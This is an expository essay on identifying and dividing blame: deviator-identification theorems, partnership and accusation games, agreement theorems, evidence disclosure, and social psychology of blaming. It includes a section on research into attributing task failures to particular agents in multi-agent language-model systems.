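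Mu and Najib prove that when the outcome is reaching or avoiding a particular state, the memory needed to find such equilibria grows only polynomially with the size of the model, although the running time can still be very long.

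## Identifying who deviated from a noisy record

Penalties for not braking at the snowy junction work only if the judge knows which car failed to brake. Often the judge has only a record that honest conduct could also have produced, and must use it to identify who broke the rules rather than to divide blame into shares. Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifying the Deviator* that a judge who can see everyone's actions can often identify the culprit, even one who tries to hide.

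### A coin game with one cheat

Alice and Bob take turns reporting the result of a coin toss. Each should toss a fair coin, but an observer sees only the reports. A counter starts at 10 and goes up by one for each report of heads and down by one for each report of tails. If both toss fair coins, the counter eventually reaches 0 with probability 1. Suppose it never does, because one of the two is making up results.

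Counting heads will catch a crude cheat who reports too many. But a careful cheat can keep normal-looking totals by reporting heads when the other player's tails bring the counter close to 0, and extra tails when the counter is far to the right.

This method leaves a different trace, in the square of the counter's position. A fair toss moves the counter from position s to s + 1 or s − 1 with equal probability, and the average of (s + 1)² and (s − 1)² is s² + 1. Each move by an honest player therefore raises the square by 1 on average, wherever the counter is. A cheat who keeps the counter above 0 while balancing heads and tails has to hold it closer to 0 than fair tosses would, so the cheat's own moves must cancel the growth from the honest players' moves.

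Alon and colleagues turn this into a rule that first checks each player's reports for an excess of heads, using two tests. If neither test finds one, the rule adds up the changes in the squared position separately for each player, giving later moves less weight. Only an honest player's total grows without limit. They prove that the rule identifies the cheat with probability 1, whatever the cheat's strategy, but the rule needs an infinitely long record.

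### The deviator theorem

The general version has n players, each with a *prescribed strategy*. The *target* is the set of records in which the group succeeds, such as those in which the counter reaches 0. A *blame function* maps each record outside the target to one player, who is identified as the deviator.

Suppose the prescribed strategies miss the target with probability less than ε. Alon and colleagues prove that there is then a blame function for which, whichever single player deviates and however they do it,

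$$\Pr(\text{target missed and an innocent player blamed})\le 2\sqrt{(n-1)\,\varepsilon}$$

When ε = 0.0001, the bound on the probability of blaming an innocent player is 0.02 for two players and 0.06 for ten. If the prescribed strategies succeed with probability 1, the probability of blaming an innocent player is 0. With two players, the bound reaches 1 at ε = 0.25, so it gives no guarantee for tasks that often fail even when everyone follows the prescribed strategies.

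The theorem also covers finite records. Suppose the counter starts at 0 and the players succeed if it returns there within a fixed number of tosses. With 10,000 tosses, honest players fail with probability about 0.008, so the bound is 0.18. Reducing it to 0.018 takes 100 million tosses.

The proof begins with an easier problem, in which the judge knows how each player would cheat. For each player i, the judge calculates a *likelihood ratio* Lᵢ, the probability of i's recorded actions under i's method of cheating divided by their probability under the prescribed strategy. The judge then blames the player with the highest ratio.

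Suppose i is cheating, and let E be the set of records for which the judge wrongly blames j. Let P(z) be the probability of record z when nobody cheats, so that Lᵢ(z)P(z) is its probability when i cheats. On every record in E, Lᵢ is no larger than Lⱼ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\Bigl(\sum_{z\in E}L_iP\Bigr)^2\le\Bigl(\sum_{z\in E}L_i^2P\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{z\in E}P\Bigr)\le\Bigl(\sum_{z\in E}L_iL_jP\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{z\in E}P\Bigr)$$

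The left side is the square of the probability of wrongly blaming j. The first factor in the last expression is the probability of E if i and j both cheated, which is at most 1. The second is the probability of E if nobody cheated, which is less than ε. With two players, the judge therefore blames the innocent one with probability less than √ε.

A real judge doesn't know how anyone would cheat. Alon and colleagues treat this as a game in which an adversary chooses who cheats and how, and the judge tries to name the cheater. The judge has a good reply to every strategy the adversary could choose, including random ones. By the minimax theorem for such games, a single rule for assigning blame, possibly a random one, does as well against all of them. If the judge instead always names the person the rule is most likely to blame, the error at most doubles, which is why the bound contains a factor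 of 2.

This argument proves that a good blame function exists but doesn't show how to construct it. Alon and colleagues could not give an explicit rule for two players who move a counter around a two-dimensional grid. In some games, though, a rule is easy to state. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns choosing 0 or 1, and whoever moves in period t should choose 1 with probability μ/t, where μ is small. They miss the target if Bob ever chooses 1 immediately after Alice does.

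Each time Alice chooses 1, she creates a risk equal to the probability that an honest Bob will choose 1 next. The rule adds up these risks and blames Alice if the total exceeds μ, and Bob otherwise. If Alice is honest, her expected total is below μ², so it exceeds μ with probability less than μ. If Bob is honest and Alice's total is at most μ, the players miss the target with probability at most μ. So the rule blames an honest player with probability at most μ.

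### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the probability that the group misses the target *and* the judge blames an innocent player, but not how often the judge is wrong once the group has missed. Alon and colleagues describe a one-round game that we can restate with two engineers. Each makes a mistake with probability 0.01 even when following procedure, and an accident happens only if both make one. An accident therefore has probability 0.0001 if both engineers are honest, and 0.01 if one of them makes a mistake deliberately.

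After an accident, the record contains two mistakes and looks the same whichever engineer erred on purpose. A blame function that outputs Alice will be wrong after every accident Bob deliberately helps cause. It still satisfies the bound of 0.02, because Bob's sabotage leads to an accident only 1% of the time. Alon and colleagues use the game to show that no blame function could improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

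A blame function also returns a name when nobody deviated and the group was unlucky. Suppose one group in 10,000 contains a deviator who makes failure certain, and each of the other groups fails with probability 0.0001. About half of all failures will then come from groups with no deviator, and the blame function will return the name of an innocent person in each. To decide how far to trust the name, the judge needs an epistemic state that includes how common deviation is.

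The theorem requires a single deviator, known prescribed strategies and a complete record of each player's actions, as well as a low failure rate under honest play. Alon and colleagues say their proof does not work when several players deviate together, and they leave open whether the result still holds in that case. The theorem would be hard to apply to the dispute between Delta and CrowdStrike, because both companies may have fallen short and they have no agreed standard for how much testing or investment each owed the other.

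The assumptions are easier to meet in game theory, where the theorist chooses the prescribed strategies. *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) uses a blame function to construct an equilibrium. If play misses its target, the function names a player, and the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can enforce from then on. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022) uses the same device for games whose state changes as players act. In both, a player who considers deviating has to expect that they will probably be the one punished.

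### When only the joint result is visible

The observer in the coin game sees each report separately. If the observer saw only the counter's position after every pair of tosses, Bob could reproduce any pattern that Alice could create by cheating, and no rule could reliably identify which of them had cheated.

Business partners are often in this position. Suppose two partners, A and B, work on a project, and outsiders learn only whether it succeeded. It fails with probability 0.1 if both work and 0.4 if either one shirks. Before the project, a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that A will shirk, a 10% chance that B will, and an 80% chance that neither will. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

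$$\Pr(\text{A shirked}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.1\times0.4+0.8\times0.1}=0.25$$

The calculation for B is identical. The last column of the table assumes that the partners behave the same way in five projects that all fail.

| | Before | After one failure | After five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shirks | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.498 |
| B shirks | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.498 |
| Neither shirks | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

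After five failures the judge is almost certain that someone is shirking, but still thinks A and B are equally likely to be the shirker. A failure is equally likely whichever of them shirks, so each one multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.4/0.4, or 1. If the judge had started out thinking A was twice as likely as B to shirk, the odds would stay at two to one however many projects failed.

Each partner knows more than the judge, because each knows whether they worked. If A worked and started with the same beliefs as the judge, A can rule out the first row and, after one failure, will put the probability that B shirked at 1/3. B can reach the same conclusion about A, even if both worked.

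### Pairwise identifiability

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives a condition for distinguishing one player's deviations from another's using a noisy public record. Two players are *pairwise identifiable* if no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other.

The partnership fails this test, since shirking by either partner makes the chance of failure 0.4. It would still fail if B's shirking did more damage than A's. For example, if B's shirking raised the chance of failure to 0.6, B could shirk at random 60% of the time. The overall chance of failure would then be 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, exactly as if A were shirking all the time.

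More detailed outcomes can fix the problem. Suppose outsiders can see whether a failed project was late or faulty:

| | Success | Late | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A shirks | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B shirks | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The overall chances of failure have not changed, but a late project now triples the odds that A shirked rather than B, and a faulty one does the reverse. Over many projects a judge can find out which partner is shirking.

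In a later *Erratum*, Fudenberg and his co-authors write the condition in terms of matrices. Each player's matrix has a row for each of that player's actions, listing the probabilities of the outcomes while everyone else does as prescribed. Its *rank* is the number of rows left after removing any that are weighted sums of the others. Pairwise identifiability requires that

$$\text{rank of the combined matrix}=\text{rank for A}+\text{rank for B}-1$$

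We subtract 1 because both matrices contain the row in which both partners work. Each partner's matrix has rank 2, so the combined matrix needs rank 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. With only two outcomes, success and failure, its rank cannot exceed 2. The three rows in the table of late and faulty projects do have rank 3.

A judge who insists on equal treatment can also lose the ability to identify a deviator. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, discuss cartel models in which economists had considered only equilibria that treat all firms alike. In these equilibria, a deviation by one firm affects outcomes in the same way as the same deviation by another, and the cartel loses some possible profit. The loss disappears if the firms may treat one another differently.

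### Why both partners have to be punished

Suppose shirking saves a partner 3 units of effort per project and raises the chance of failure by 0.3. Outsiders who see only success or failure must then fine A and B at least 10 units each per failure to deter them from shirking. Even when neither shirks, one project in ten fails, so with a fine of 10 each partner still pays an average of 1 unit per project.

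A could pay the fine to B instead of to an outsider, so that the partnership kept the money. But B would then gain from failures, and by shirking would collect an extra 3 units on average as well as saving 3 units of effort. No payment between the partners can deter both of them, so the fines have to leave the partnership. (The same difficulty affects liability rules that must share out a fixed total.)

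If outsiders can distinguish late projects from faulty ones, the partners can keep the money. A pays B 15 units when a project is late, and B pays A 15 when it is faulty. If both work, the payments cancel out on average. If A shirks, A pays 15 with probability 0.3 and receives 15 with probability 0.1. A then loses 3 on average, which cancels the saving in effort. B faces the same incentive.

Partners who keep working together can use future cooperation in place of fines. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, show that some value is still lost when nobody can tell the partners apart. In their model each partner secretly chooses an effort a, at a personal cost of qa². The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the two efforts, up to 1, and a success is worth 1 to each partner. With q = 2.8, their formulas give these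 results:

| | Each partner's effort | Chance of success | Each partner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium if they work together once | 0.179 | 0.357 | 0.268 |
| Best equilibrium if they keep working together | 0.500 | 1 | 0.300 |
| Best result with equal efforts | 0.357 | 0.714 | 0.357 |

In the best repeated equilibrium, each partner contributes 0.5 until the first failure, after which both drop to 0.179 forever. The partners work harder than is efficient because at the efficient level 29% of projects would fail, and each failure would have to lead to punishment for both. Contributing 0.5 each makes failure impossible, so they never have to carry out the punishment, but the extra effort leaves each with a payoff 16% below the efficient one.

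For values of q between about 2.79 and 3, Radner and colleagues prove that greater patience cannot close the gap, as long as the partners care even slightly less about the future than about the present. Someone whose effort is hidden needs a reward after success as well as a punishment after failure. When both efforts are hidden, both partners must be able to receive their rewards at the same time, so their average payoffs must stay below the best that is feasible. If only A's effort were hidden, B could give up some payoff to reward A after a success and be compensated after a failure, and sufficiently patient partners could come close to full efficiency.

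Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin show that pairwise identifiability removes this obstacle more generally. Given their other conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of payoffs in which each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. Better information about who caused a failure is therefore valuable even if nobody shirks, because it lets the group deter shirking without punishing everyone. Groups that lack this information may also punish the wrong party, which can start a cycle of reprisals.

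### Finding the culprit in logs of AI teams

Software developers face a version of this problem when several language models work as a team. Each model is an *agent* with its own role, such as searching the web or checking an answer, and a log records what the agents do. If the team fails, developers want to know which agent to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failure logs, had experts mark the agent and step responsible for each failure, and tested whether a language model could find them. Later work uses stronger models and more detailed logs.

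| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' logs, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| A newer set of 220 failures, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The same 220 failures, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' logs, November 2026 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| A set of 1,140 much longer logs, November 2026 | about 52% | 22–24% |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the 220 failures, and *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports the November results. The rows don't cleanly measure progress, because the models, methods and logs all differ. GPT-4o, given the whole log at once and the correct answer to the task, found the right agent in about 55% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5, also given the whole log at once, reached 66% in Luo and colleagues' tests. Their own method, which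 selects and links the steps that led to the final result, improved accuracy by 4 percentage points for identifying the agent and 18 for identifying the step.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it compares is markedly less accurate at finding the exact step responsible for a failure than at naming the agent. It also finds that two methods that impose a structure on the log become worse at naming the agent in some longer logs.

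These teams violate the deviator theorem's assumption of a single deviator. Zhang and colleagues found that several agents often make mistakes in the same run, and their annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases. By convention, they blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses a similar definition. If two mistakes would each have been enough to cause the failure, no step is responsible under that definition.

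Chen and colleagues follow another convention. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check it, lets it through, they blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. Zhang and colleagues, under their rule, would blame the agent that invented the fact. An accuracy score therefore partly measures agreement with a convention. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a benchmark of 289 cases that experts labelled from several perspectives.

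The prescribed strategies are also unknown. Developers instruct the agents in ordinary language without specifying how probable each action should be, so a judge has no baseline for calculating a likelihood ratio. In Chen and colleagues' data, the teams failed in 220 of 380 runs. If teams that followed their instructions faithfully failed that often, the theorem's bound for two agents would be about 1.5, which rules out nothing.

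The gaps in the logs are easier to fix. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably identify the culprit in at least 21% of Zhang and colleagues' cases, because the logs contain what the agents produced but not the instructions and messages they received. Restoring that kind of information in their own 220 cases raised accuracy from 54% to 65.9% in identifying the responsible agent and from 17% to 30.3% in identifying the faulty step. Letting the judge re-run the system to test its diagnoses raised step accuracy to 33.3% but barely changed agent accuracy.

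Developers who want to improve a team may not need to know which agent was at fault in every log. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one hand-built team, all three methods often identified the wrong agent in individual logs, but in the combined results each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault.

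## Predicting whether the parties will accuse each other

Developers who search a failed run for the agent at fault are outsiders, as were the judges who divided blame or named a deviator. The parties themselves may accuse each other regardless of what an outsider would conclude. Predicting when they will requires a rule for accusing, which the allocation models don't contain. Most of the derivations below are new, though some parts come from published models. The first derivations assume that the parties say what they believe, and later ones give them something to gain.

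### Sincere accusations

Suppose each party scores everyone's blame, including its own, and accuses whoever has the highest score, but stays silent if nobody scores higher than itself. If all the parties use the same scores, accusations cannot form a circle, because each accused party has a higher score than its accuser, so scores rise along any chain of accusations and the chain cannot return to its start. This holds for degrees of responsibility, Shapley shares or any other score.

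Circles become possible when each party has its own scores:

| Whose scores | A | B | C | Accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |
| B's | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | C |
| C's | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |

Each of the three parties accepts 0.2 of the blame, so together they accept only 0.6. If they averaged their scores, each would have 1/3 and nobody would accuse anyone. If each instead accused everyone it thought more blameworthy than itself, every pair would accuse each other.

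Private scores do not always produce accusations. In Friedenberg and Halpern's committee, for example, the members who voted no had no sincere reason to accuse any one colleague.

In every sincere circle, at least one member gets a higher score from its accuser than from itself. The scores that members give their targets add up to more than the scores they give themselves, because each member scores its target above itself. Each member is also somebody's target, so both sums cover the same people. The first sum can therefore be larger only if some accuser scores its target higher than the target scores itself. This disagreement matters because Chen and Chaudhry (2024), in *The Blame Game*, found that people return blame more often when they think they don't deserve it.

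A different rule for accusing can produce a circle even when the parties agree on everything. *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2025) proposes that one player blames another for not choosing a response that would have been best for the blamed player and better for both. For example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If one hunts the stag and the other a hare, the stag hunter can blame the hare hunter, who would also have done better by joining in, but the hare hunter cannot blame the stag hunter. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, neither can blame the other.

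In the earlier coin game, two players lose when their choices don't match. Under this rule, each blames the other for not matching, even if they agree on every fact and every score. This happens because the rule bases blame on whether the other player could have helped, without comparing the two players' faults. In Vravosinos's experiment, people asked to imagine the results of several games blamed the other player more when that player could have helped.

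### When honest disagreement cannot last

Two people who score each other by expected responsibility can disagree because they have seen different evidence. But once they start accusing each other, each accusation is evidence of what the accuser has seen.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both think at first that their rocks are equally likely to have broken the bottle. Each then notices a separate clue that points to the right child 60% of the time. Suzy's clue points to Billy and Billy's points to Suzy, so each accuses the other. If each knows that the other is sincere and how reliable the clues are, each can infer the other's clue from the accusation. The clues cancel out, so both children return to 50% and neither has a reason to keep accusing the other. If Billy's clue were 80% reliable instead, both would end up 73% sure that Suzy broke the bottle, and only Billy would have a reason to keep accusing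 the other.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

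His theorem concerns the probability of an event, but similar reasoning covers expected responsibility. Suppose it were common knowledge that A expects B to be more responsible and that B expects A to be. Take all the situations consistent with their common knowledge, and group together those that A cannot tell apart. In every group, A expects B's responsibility to be higher, so B's average over all the groups is higher too. Grouping together the situations that B cannot tell apart gives A the higher average. Both averages use the same situations and starting probabilities, so they cannot both be right, and the two expectations cannot be common knowledge.

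Two people can keep disagreeing even when both know that they disagree. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example in which two people assign different probabilities to an event and both know that they do. They can continue to disagree because their disagreement is not common knowledge. When people who are known to be sincere accuse each other openly, they can no longer keep disagreeing for this reason, although it may take several rounds to reach that point.

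The disagreement can last if the parties start with different probabilities. Suppose two business partners, like those in the earlier example, can see only whether their joint projects fail. If each starts out thinking the other is twice as likely to be the one whose work falls short, further failures will change neither opinion.

Disagreement about costs can have the same effect on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score, even if the parties agree on every probability. Say a vendor and an airline could each have lowered the chance of mass cancellations by 0.6. Each thinks its own precaution would have cost an extra 5 and the other's an extra 2. With N = 10, each gives itself a blameworthiness of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the other 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so they accuse each other. Invoices might settle a disagreement about a price, but if the parties disagree about how much weight the strain on their staff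 deserves, Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect them to converge, because the disagreement is not about a fact.

The parties may also mean different things by the same words. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) shows that when this happens, people with the same starting probabilities can agree to disagree. A vendor and an airline might both know which tests the vendor ran but still disagree about whether it "tested the update properly". If neither realizes that the other uses the phrase differently, each will think the other is denying something they both know.

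Halpern and Kets also prove a limit on this effect. Suppose the parties understand that their meanings differ, and the two meanings give different answers only in situations with a total starting probability of 0.1. Then it cannot be common knowledge that the parties' probabilities are more than 0.1 apart. A contract that defines adequate testing more precisely therefore reduces how far honest parties can disagree about whether it took place.

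An official inquiry can also help, depending on how it releases its findings. Halpern and Kets prove that people who start with the same probabilities and interpret words alike will hold identical beliefs after a public message, if that message contains all their information. Sending the same message to each party privately may not work, because neither can be sure the other received it.

### Accusing before a judge who divides a fixed total

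Sincerity is a strong assumption when a judge is listening. Suppose a judge has one unit of blame to divide between two parties, A and B, and will split it equally if neither accuses the other. Each unit of blame lowers a party's payoff by 10, and making an accusation lowers it by 1. An unanswered accusation moves 0.2 units of blame from the accuser to the accused. If both accuse, the accusations cancel out. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

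| | B keeps quiet | B accuses |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | −5, −5 | −7, −4 |
| A accuses | −4, −7 | −6, −6 |

As in the earlier game between two firms, each party does better by accusing the other, no matter what the other does. Both therefore accuse, and each loses 1 more than if both had kept quiet. This happens even if neither believes the other is more at fault.

More generally, accusing is worthwhile in this game when

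$$\text{price of blame}\times\text{share moved}>\text{cost of accusing}$$

Here the left side is 10 × 0.2 = 2 and the right side is 1. If the judge gave accusations less weight and moved only 0.05, the left side would fall to 0.5 and both parties would keep quiet. Raising the stakes has the opposite effect. If blame were 30 per unit, the left side would be 1.5 even with a move of 0.05, and an accusation would again be worth making.

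The penalty for accusing may also depend on whether the accusation succeeds. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) models several people deciding whether to accuse the same person before a judge. An accuser suffers retaliation or stigma only if the judge does not convict. If the penalty of 1 in the two-party game likewise applied only to accusations that moved no blame, a lone accuser would lose 3 instead of 4. This would make accusing a quiet party more attractive, but a party that answered an accusation would still lose 6.

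If there are more than two parties and each accuses someone else in the group, the accusations must include a circle. The number of parties is finite, so a chain of accusations starting from any party eventually returns to one it has already passed. But if an accusation moves the same amount of blame whoever its target is, the game does not predict whom each party will accuse. Each party might still choose the target it sincerely believes is most blameworthy.

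The two lawsuits between Delta and CrowdStrike are consistent with both sincere disagreement and strategic accusation. To tell which explanation is right, an observer would need to see whether the companies keep accusing each other once they no longer benefit from it, because strategic accusers would stop and sincere ones might continue.

### Removing the incentive

An accusation no longer benefits the accuser when it cannot lower the accuser's own score. Suppose an accusation still raises the other party's score by 0.2 but leaves the accuser's unchanged. Accusing a quiet party then leaves the accuser with −6 instead of −5, and answering an accusation leaves it with −8 instead of −7. Both parties do better by keeping quiet, even though an accusation still does as much damage to the accused as before. Under Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, an accusation cannot lower the accuser's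 score when the loss required both parties' mistakes. A party might still accuse in retaliation, but not to lower its own score.

A judge who has to divide a fixed total could try to remove the incentive by basing each party's share entirely on what the others say. With two parties, this works only if the judge ignores both of them. A's share would depend only on B's statements, and B's share only on A's. If B's statements changed A's share, B's share would have to change by the same amount in the opposite direction to keep the total fixed, so B would be affecting its own share.

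de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, study this problem for larger groups. Each member reports only how the others compare with one another, and no report affects the reporter's own share. They also require the rule to follow the reports whenever a single division agrees with all of them. For three members, only one rule meets these conditions, and it distributes the whole amount only when the reports are consistent.

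The three parties in the accusation circle do not have consistent reports. A thinks B deserves 5/3 as much blame as C, B thinks the same of C compared with A, and C thinks the same of A compared with B. No division can agree with all three. The rule gives each party

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{5}{3}+\frac{3}{5}}=\frac{15}{49}\approx0.306$$

Together they pay for 92% of the loss, and nobody pays for the rest.

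De Clippel and colleagues can assign the whole amount when there are four or more parties. With four, the judge splits the bill into four equal parts. For each part, the judge uses three parties' reports to set what those three pay, and the fourth party pays whatever is left. A different party pays the remainder of each part. No party can lower its own bill by what it reports, true or false, so if making a report takes even a little effort, a party that cares only about its own bill will not make one.

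### A judge who allows for motives

The judge in the model so far moves 0.2 of the blame whenever an accusation goes unanswered, without considering why it was made. A Bayesian judge would compare how likely A is to accuse B when B is at fault with how likely A is to do so when A is at fault. If A accuses B 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the accusation triples the odds that B is at fault. But A then gains more from accusing B falsely. If A responds by accusing B whoever is at fault, the two probabilities are equal, and the judge learns nothing from the accusation.

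The parties may keep accusing each other, even though their accusations don't persuade the judge, if the judge treats silence as an admission. Suppose the judge expects both to accuse and would add 0.2 to the share of anyone who didn't. Each party loses 6 by accusing, including 1 for the accusation itself, and would lose 7 by staying silent, so both accuse. Any addition above 0.1 would be enough to keep both accusing.

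In another equilibrium, neither party accuses the other, the judge gives no weight to a lone accusation, and each party pays 5. The parties and the stakes are the same in both equilibria, but the judge responds differently to behaviour that nobody expects. Bayes' rule does not determine the right response to such behaviour, because it has probability zero in equilibrium.

Penalties for false accusations can give the judge a better reason to draw a conclusion from silence. Suppose exactly one of two firms caused a loss and both know which. The judge initially thinks each is equally likely to be the culprit, and charges each firm 10 times the probability that it is. A true accusation costs the accuser 1, and a false one costs more.

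If a false accusation costs less than 5, there is an equilibrium in which both firms accuse and the judge still thinks each equally likely to be guilty. The culprit pays 5 plus the cost of its false accusation, which is less than the 10 it would pay if the judge treated its silence as an admission. If a false accusation costs more than 5, the culprit keeps quiet and only the innocent firm accuses, so the judge can correctly infer guilt from silence.

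Penalties for false accusations are less effective when the cause is uncertain. If each firm sincerely thinks the other is probably the culprit, neither expects to be penalized, and both may accuse even when the penalty is high.

Criminal law often limits what a jury may infer from a suspect's silence. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that this protection helped only the guilty, since an innocent person would want to speak. Seidmann and Stein (2000) argue in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* that it can also help innocent people who tell the truth but cannot corroborate it. If silence counts against suspects, guilty ones will lie whenever they think they are unlikely to be caught. Jurors who understand this will discount every uncorroborated denial, including the true ones. If suspects have a right to silence, some guilty ones will stay silent rather than risk being caught lying,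 which makes the remaining denials more credible.

In a later version of the model, suspects know whether they are guilty but not what the witnesses will report. *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann, 2005) finds that a right to silence can reduce wrongful convictions and may lower the overall conviction rate without changing how many suspects confess. The trial model in *An economic theory of the Fifth Amendment* (Mialon, 2005) is less favourable to the right, which can improve welfare there only if juries are unduly biased against defendants.

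These arguments do not transfer easily to two companies disputing a fixed loss. If a judge declines to hold one company's silence against it, the other may have to pay more. American law also allows adverse inferences from silence in noncriminal cases, so a company accused by its rival may reasonably expect to lose something by not replying.

Accusing back can make matters worse when the judge doesn't have to divide a fixed total of blame. In *United States v. Romanello*, Judge Goldberg warned that when co-defendants accuse each other, the jury may believe none of them and convict them all. Suppose that in the two-party game, mutual accusation raises each party's score to 0.7. Each then gets −8 if both accuse. Accusing is still better against a quiet opponent, but a party that expects to be accused now does better by keeping quiet, which gives it −7. There are two equilibria in which one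 party accuses and the other doesn't. In a third, each accuses with probability 1/2, so both accuse a quarter of the time.

### Evidence that a party can show or withhold

An accuser may have a document or log that the judge can check. Suppose a vendor has a log proving that its share of the blame is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the judge initially thinks each equally likely. The vendor can withhold the log but cannot alter it. If the judge assigned the average, 0.5, to a vendor that withheld its log, a vendor whose log proved 0.2 would show it. The judge would then know that a withheld log proved 0.5 or 0.8, which average 0.65, so a vendor at 0.5 would show its log too. Only a vendor at 0.8 would have nothing to gain by showing its log, so the judge can conclude that a vendor withholding its log has a share of 0.8.

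This reasoning depends on the judge knowing that the log exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the vendor never kept one, regardless of its share. A vendor at 0.8 can then hide its log and claim to have none, and the judge's best estimate for any vendor that produces no log is 0.575. The vendor at 0.8 pays for 0.225 less than its true share, while a vendor that really has no log pays for 0.075 more than the average share. Like Seidmann and Stein's innocent suspects, the vendor without a log is worse off because it cannot prove its claim.

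Verifiable evidence can rule out false accusations without stopping the parties from accusing each other. The vendor may be able to prove that the airline neglected its crew-scheduling system, and the airline may be able to prove that the vendor skipped a test. If the loss required both failures, both accusations are true. Each party has a reason to present its evidence if the judge will then shift some of the blame to the other.

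Many disputes fall between unsupported claims and conclusive proof, because parties can exaggerate but face a penalty for doing so. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two fully informed parties with opposing interests, who face larger penalties for larger misstatements. The person deciding between them learns something from their reports, but not everything they know.

### Blame as a trade of warmth for competence

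People also accuse each other where no judge is dividing a bill, such as at home or at work. Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2019), in *Thanking, apologizing, bragging, and blaming*, offer an explanation based on how these exchanges affect people's images. Their *responsibility exchange theory* treats all four kinds of statement as ways to move credit or blame from one person to another. Simmons (2019), in *Thanking and Apologizing*, summarizes the effects that the theory assumes:

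| Statement | Speaker's warmth | Speaker's competence | Listener's warmth | Listener's competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking or apologizing | Rises | Usually falls | Rises | Rises |
| Bragging or blaming | Falls | Rises | Falls | Falls |

Apologizing takes little effort, but it usually makes the speaker look less competent. Blaming the other party can make the speaker look more competent but also less considerate.

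The theory predicts that both the wrongdoer and the victim will prefer an apology to an accusation, so accusations should be fairly rare. It also predicts that a victim who has not received an apology will first try to steer the conversation towards one. Under the theory, people will be less willing to apologize when looking competent matters more, and much less willing after the other person has blamed them.

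Chaudhry and Loewenstein tested the part of the theory about credit in live chats between 207 pairs. One member of each pair secretly had an easier task, and the higher score set both people's pay. Thanks appeared in 68% of the chats and bragging in 14%. When the lower scorer did not offer thanks, 59% of the higher scorers steered the conversation towards it. Blame may work differently, because two people can both be at fault and disagree about how much. *Say You're Sorry* reports that asking for an apology can undermine reconciliation, particularly when responsibility is unclear or disputed.

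We can add these effects to the accusation game. Let k be what an accuser gains by looking more competent and w what they lose by looking less warm, in the same units as the other payoffs. Before the judge, an accuser gains 2 from the shift in blame and loses 1 by making the accusation, so accusing is worthwhile if w is less than k + 1. With no blame to shift, it is worthwhile only if k is greater than w + 1. The same two people might therefore accuse each other in court but not at dinner, where there is no blame to shift.

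It is not clear that k is positive. Higgins (2025), in *The Belief–Behavior Gap in Failure Contexts*, asked 184 people to rate a teammate after a failed maths task, using scales from −30 to 30. On average, they rated a teammate who blamed their partner lower than one who blamed nobody, both for warmth (−4.6 against 12.5) and for competence (5.3 against 11.9). In a smaller study with real money at stake, people paid most for advice from teammates who had blamed their partner, but the differences were not statistically significant. If the ratings are the better guide, people who blame others to look competent are making a mistake, though they may keep doing it as long as they expect it to work.

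When both people are at fault, an apology also affects how they divide the blame. Chicago Booth's *What prevents us from saying sorry* describes research by Shereen Chaudhry and Valeria Burdea, using the example of two colleagues, Fran and Saul, who miss a flight. Saul kept Fran waiting for 20 minutes while he packed, and Fran then took a 20-minute detour because she didn't use GPS. If only one of them apologizes, that person appears to accept all the blame, so each may wait for the other to apologize first.

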